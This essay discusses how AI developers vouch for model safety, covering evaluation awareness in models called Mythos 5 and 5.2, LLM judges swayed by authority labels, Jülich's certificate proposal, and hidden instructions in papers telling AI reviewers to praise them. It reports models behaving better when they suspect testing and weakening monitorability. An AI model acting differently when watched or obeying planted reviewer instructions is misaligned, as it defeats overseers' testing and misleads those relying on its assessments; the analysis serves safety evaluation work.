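When a person says that an act would hurt someone and then does it, others take the statement as proof that the person knew better, and blame that person more. Mythos 5's statements about harm did not reliably predict its behaviour. A developer who cites a model's sensible answers about right and wrong as evidence of its safety therefore needs to show separately that the model acts on them.

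### Vouching for a model that may recognise the test

When a developer gives a safety assurance, the assurance has a speaker with interests and a legal address, but the product may behave differently when tested. Brakes don't work better because an engineer is testing them, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, but people at the company had arranged this and were to blame. An AI developer can run honest tests, report them accurately and still mislead itself and everyone else about how the model behaves outside them.

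AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure of 43% came from different tests and counted only cases in which such awareness affected a choice. A model can suspect a test almost every time, while that suspicion affects its behaviour much less often.

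A model does nothing wrong by suspecting that it is being tested. cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to say that it suspects a test, but encourage it to act as if the consequences may be real. A fully invariant model would be as easy to test as a set of brakes, however suspicious it was. The 96% figure therefore means that most of the evidence comes from situations in which Mythos 5.2 had some reason to behave well, which does not show that the model is unsafe.

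If a model breaks the rules in 30 of 1,000 test scenarios, its developer might report a failure rate of 3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, its failure rate in the other 40 could be anything from 0% to 75%, because those 40 could include none of the failures or all 30. If the developer publishes the breakdown and it shows 2 failures in those 40, the observed rate is 5%, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The 40 scenarios may also have been unusual in other ways, such as being duller.

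Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would suspect that most of those were tests too. The developer could instead run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and report the difference in the model's behavior. A small difference would be good evidence that the model behaves the same either way, provided the second version seemed less like a test to the model.

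Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company says it is making its tests more realistic and will also keep using other arguments for safety. One alternative is to monitor models while they work, often by having a second model read their actions and written reasoning. But AISI found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, and Anthropic says its models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers think.

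A model can also mistake real life for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to treat the situation as simulated. A developer therefore has a weak case for dismissing a failed test on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested.

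Vouching for an AI model is more like writing a job reference than certifying a machine, because a model may behave well in tests just as applicants do at interviews. Employers deal with this by asking someone who has seen the applicant on ordinary working days. But the comparison is limited because a human applicant is one person with one career and one reputation, while millions of copies of a model may be running on the day it is released.

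### When the reader is a machine

A bank choosing an AI supplier might receive several system cards of more than 200 pages each and have a language model read them and list any concerns. The model can probably tell a promise from a forecast at least as well as a hurried employee can, so in that limited sense it provides uptake. But the model loses nothing if an assurance is false. The bank relies on that assurance, perhaps without anyone there having read it. If the supplier's staff also had a model write the card, an assurance could pass from one company to the other without any person having thought about it.

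Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that claims of authority can sway such a reader. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), language models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. In some trials, the models first saw answers from "peers", which were all correct, mixed or all wrong. In half of those trials, the peers were labelled as authorities. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it endorsed a falsehood. Each score in the table is the average over 6,000 answers.

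| Peers' answers | No authority label | Authority label |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Mixed | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| All wrong | 0.255 | 0.397 |

Without peers, the average was 0.142. The label made almost no difference when at least some of the peers were right. When all the peers were wrong, the label raised endorsement of falsehoods by more than half. A file of documents from one developer resembles the last row, because if the developer is mistaken about its model, nothing in the file is likely to contradict the mistake.

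The same paper looked at how seeing peers' answers affected models grading other models' work. The effects went in opposite directions for Mistral's models and Google's Gemma models, so a bank that changed its reviewing software might get different verdicts without knowing why.

Other experiments attached labels to answers and asked a model to judge which was better. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that verdicts shifted when labels attributed answers to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges consistently preferred experts, then humans, then language models, then unknown sources. The judges almost never mentioned the label when giving their reasons, and in one test GPT-4o mentioned it 0% of the time. An auditor who read only the stated reasons would have missed nearly all of the bias.

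*The Silent Judge* argues that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote an answer. That is right for a quiz, but less so for a safety assurance, since a finding by METR should count for more than the same sentence from a marketing department. The danger is unverified labels, because anyone can type "reviewed by independent experts". A bank could guard against this by having its model read each document twice, once with the names and credentials removed. If the verdict changed, an employee would check whether the experts existed and what they had reviewed.

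None of these experiments used compliance documents. *Belief in Authority* (2026) also criticises earlier work for relying on artificial cues, such as fake references and the phrase "I am an expert", and for measuring only a single response. The criticism has less force here, since a supplier's sales documents may well contain such phrases. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) argues that when a model must decide between competing claimants, a job title conveys more than credibility, and more authority does not simply produce more compliance.

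A supplier could also write for the machine on purpose. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable assessment. Consumer law usually judges a statement by how a reasonable person would have understood it, but a reasonable person would never have seen instructions hidden this way. A court might instead have to decide whether the supplier meant to manipulate the bank's software, and whether the bank was reasonable to rely on that software to do the reading.

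### A certificate for every flat claim

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that a machine be allowed to say flatly that a claim about an important public matter is true or false only if it can produce a certificate that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". Journalists and experts usually speak as identifiable people who can correct themselves or face legal action later. A machine's verdict may reach millions of people with nobody clearly in that position, so Jülich wants the grounds to be available when the machine makes the claim.

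The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that nobody should assert that a number with a given property exists until they can construct one, or deny that it exists until they can show that it is impossible. Failing to find such a number doesn't prove that none exists. Jülich applies the same rule to machines without claiming that they reason as Brouwer did, or that they can make assertions at all. "Undetermined" means that the machine is not entitled to a verdict, though the claim itself may still be true or false.

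A certificate would set out the claim, the evidence that settles it, the assumptions, the cases covered, the date and the source of the evidence. It would have to apply to the case in question, since a genuine report about one oil lease proves nothing about another. The rules would also have to state who can demand a re-examination and what they can challenge.

Jülich's example is a fictional cabinet secretary accused of taking payments in return for oil leases. Under the declared standard, the payments must be worth at least $500,000. Early records put their value between $300,000 and $800,000, and no institution has yet found a link between the payments and the leases, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later records narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, and a congressional committee finds the link, so the chatbot may now say that the secretary's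 conduct meets the standard for serious corruption. A citizen can accept this reasoning and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000.

Jülich also proves that a system that gave a properly certified yes or no to every question in its range would amount to a method for settling all of those questions. Where no such method exists, the system's designers must choose among issuing verdicts without certificates, treating a lack of proof as disproof, excluding the hard questions, and letting the system answer "Undetermined". Jülich defends the last option because it is the only one that keeps the hard questions in the system's range without presenting them as settled.

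### "This model is safe for teenagers"

Under this rule, the chatbot could not tell the mother that it was safe for her son until someone had defined "safe for teenagers". The table shows one possible standard with invented evidence. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which Jülich would accept only if the rules explained how to draw a conclusion from them.

| Requirement | Evidence so far | Status |
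|---|---|---|
| At most 1 harmful reply per 1,000 conversations about self-harm | 3 in 6,000 test conversations, so probably between 0.1 and 1.5 per 1,000 | Undetermined |
| Teenage protections cover at least 95% of teenagers' accounts without anyone changing a setting | 970 of 1,000 accounts checked, so probably between 95.7% and 98.0% | Met |
| A public health body finds that months of regular use do not leave teenagers worse off | No finding yet | Undetermined |

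The mother would learn that the chatbot was not entitled to call itself safe or unsafe for teenagers, and why. The model appears to meet the first requirement, because 3 in 6,000 is half the permitted rate, but so few failures are also consistent with a rate above the limit. If the developer ran 20,000 conversations and found 10 harmful replies, the observed rate would be the same, but the range of plausible rates would narrow to between 0.2 and 0.9 per 1,000, and the model would meet the requirement. If the rules made every requirement essential and the protections had covered only 900 of the 1,000 accounts, the chatbot would have to say that the model did not meet the standard.

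She could also object to the standard. If teenagers have a million conversations about self-harm with the chatbot every month, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 harmful replies a month. Most parents would want to know who had agreed to that limit. They could not ask this if the company said only that it "helps keep teens safe", because that claim states no limit.

Safety claims are harder to prove than the corruption claim in Jülich's example. One proven exchange of money for leases establishes corruption, whereas clearing the secretary means ruling out every possible exchange. Showing that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is like clearing the secretary, because it means covering everything they might do with the chatbot, and a single serious failure can defeat the claim. An honest machine could therefore rarely answer "yes" to a broad question about safety. Developers would have an incentive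 to make narrower claims instead, such as that the model refuses to give instructions for self-harm, and parents could learn more from those.

The certificate would also have to address evaluation awareness. The 6,000 test conversations show how the model treats real teenagers only if it behaves the same way with them as it does in tests, and the certificate would have to list this assumption and support it. Without that support, it would remain unclear whether the first requirement was met, however many test conversations the developer ran.

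### What a certificate cannot settle

Jülich concedes that certificates cannot make a standard legitimate, and leaves the choice of the 1 in 1,000 figure to legal, democratic or specialist institutions. If developers funded and influenced the public health body, its finding might still qualify under the rules, and the machine would then present a compromised judgement as a certified fact. Outsiders could see that the claim depended on that body and challenge it, but the certificate would not reveal the influence.

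Abstaining also has consequences. A school that has to choose software before September cannot wait for a verdict, so it needs a separate rule for cases where the answer is "Undetermined". Some parents will take the word to mean "dangerous", and others will stop noticing it. Jülich warns that groups with less data available about them may receive this answer more often. Teenagers who write in Welsh, for example, might wait years for a verdict that English speakers already have.

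A developer could reduce the number of abstentions without learning anything, by loosening a threshold or declaring hard questions out of scope. Jülich would have outsiders audit such changes and would log the exclusions separately. The system could also imply a safety verdict that it is not allowed to state. "Thousands of families use me every day" makes no explicit claim about safety, but many parents would take it to mean that the system is safe. The rule would apply to such a sentence only if the system recognised the implied verdict, and Jülich does not claim to have solved how to identify claims in free conversation.

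Perhaps few people would look at the certificates. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer. Certificates would then help most parents only through the journalists, auditors and rival companies who did check them. The proposal is also still theoretical, and its only worked case is fictional.

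The rule would cover the machine's statements but not the company's. A chatbot might correctly answer "Undetermined" when a mother asks whether it is safe for her son, while its developer advertises it as safe beside the conversation. Jülich leaves out human speakers because they can be held accountable for their words later, which for the families now suing OpenAI has meant waiting for a court.
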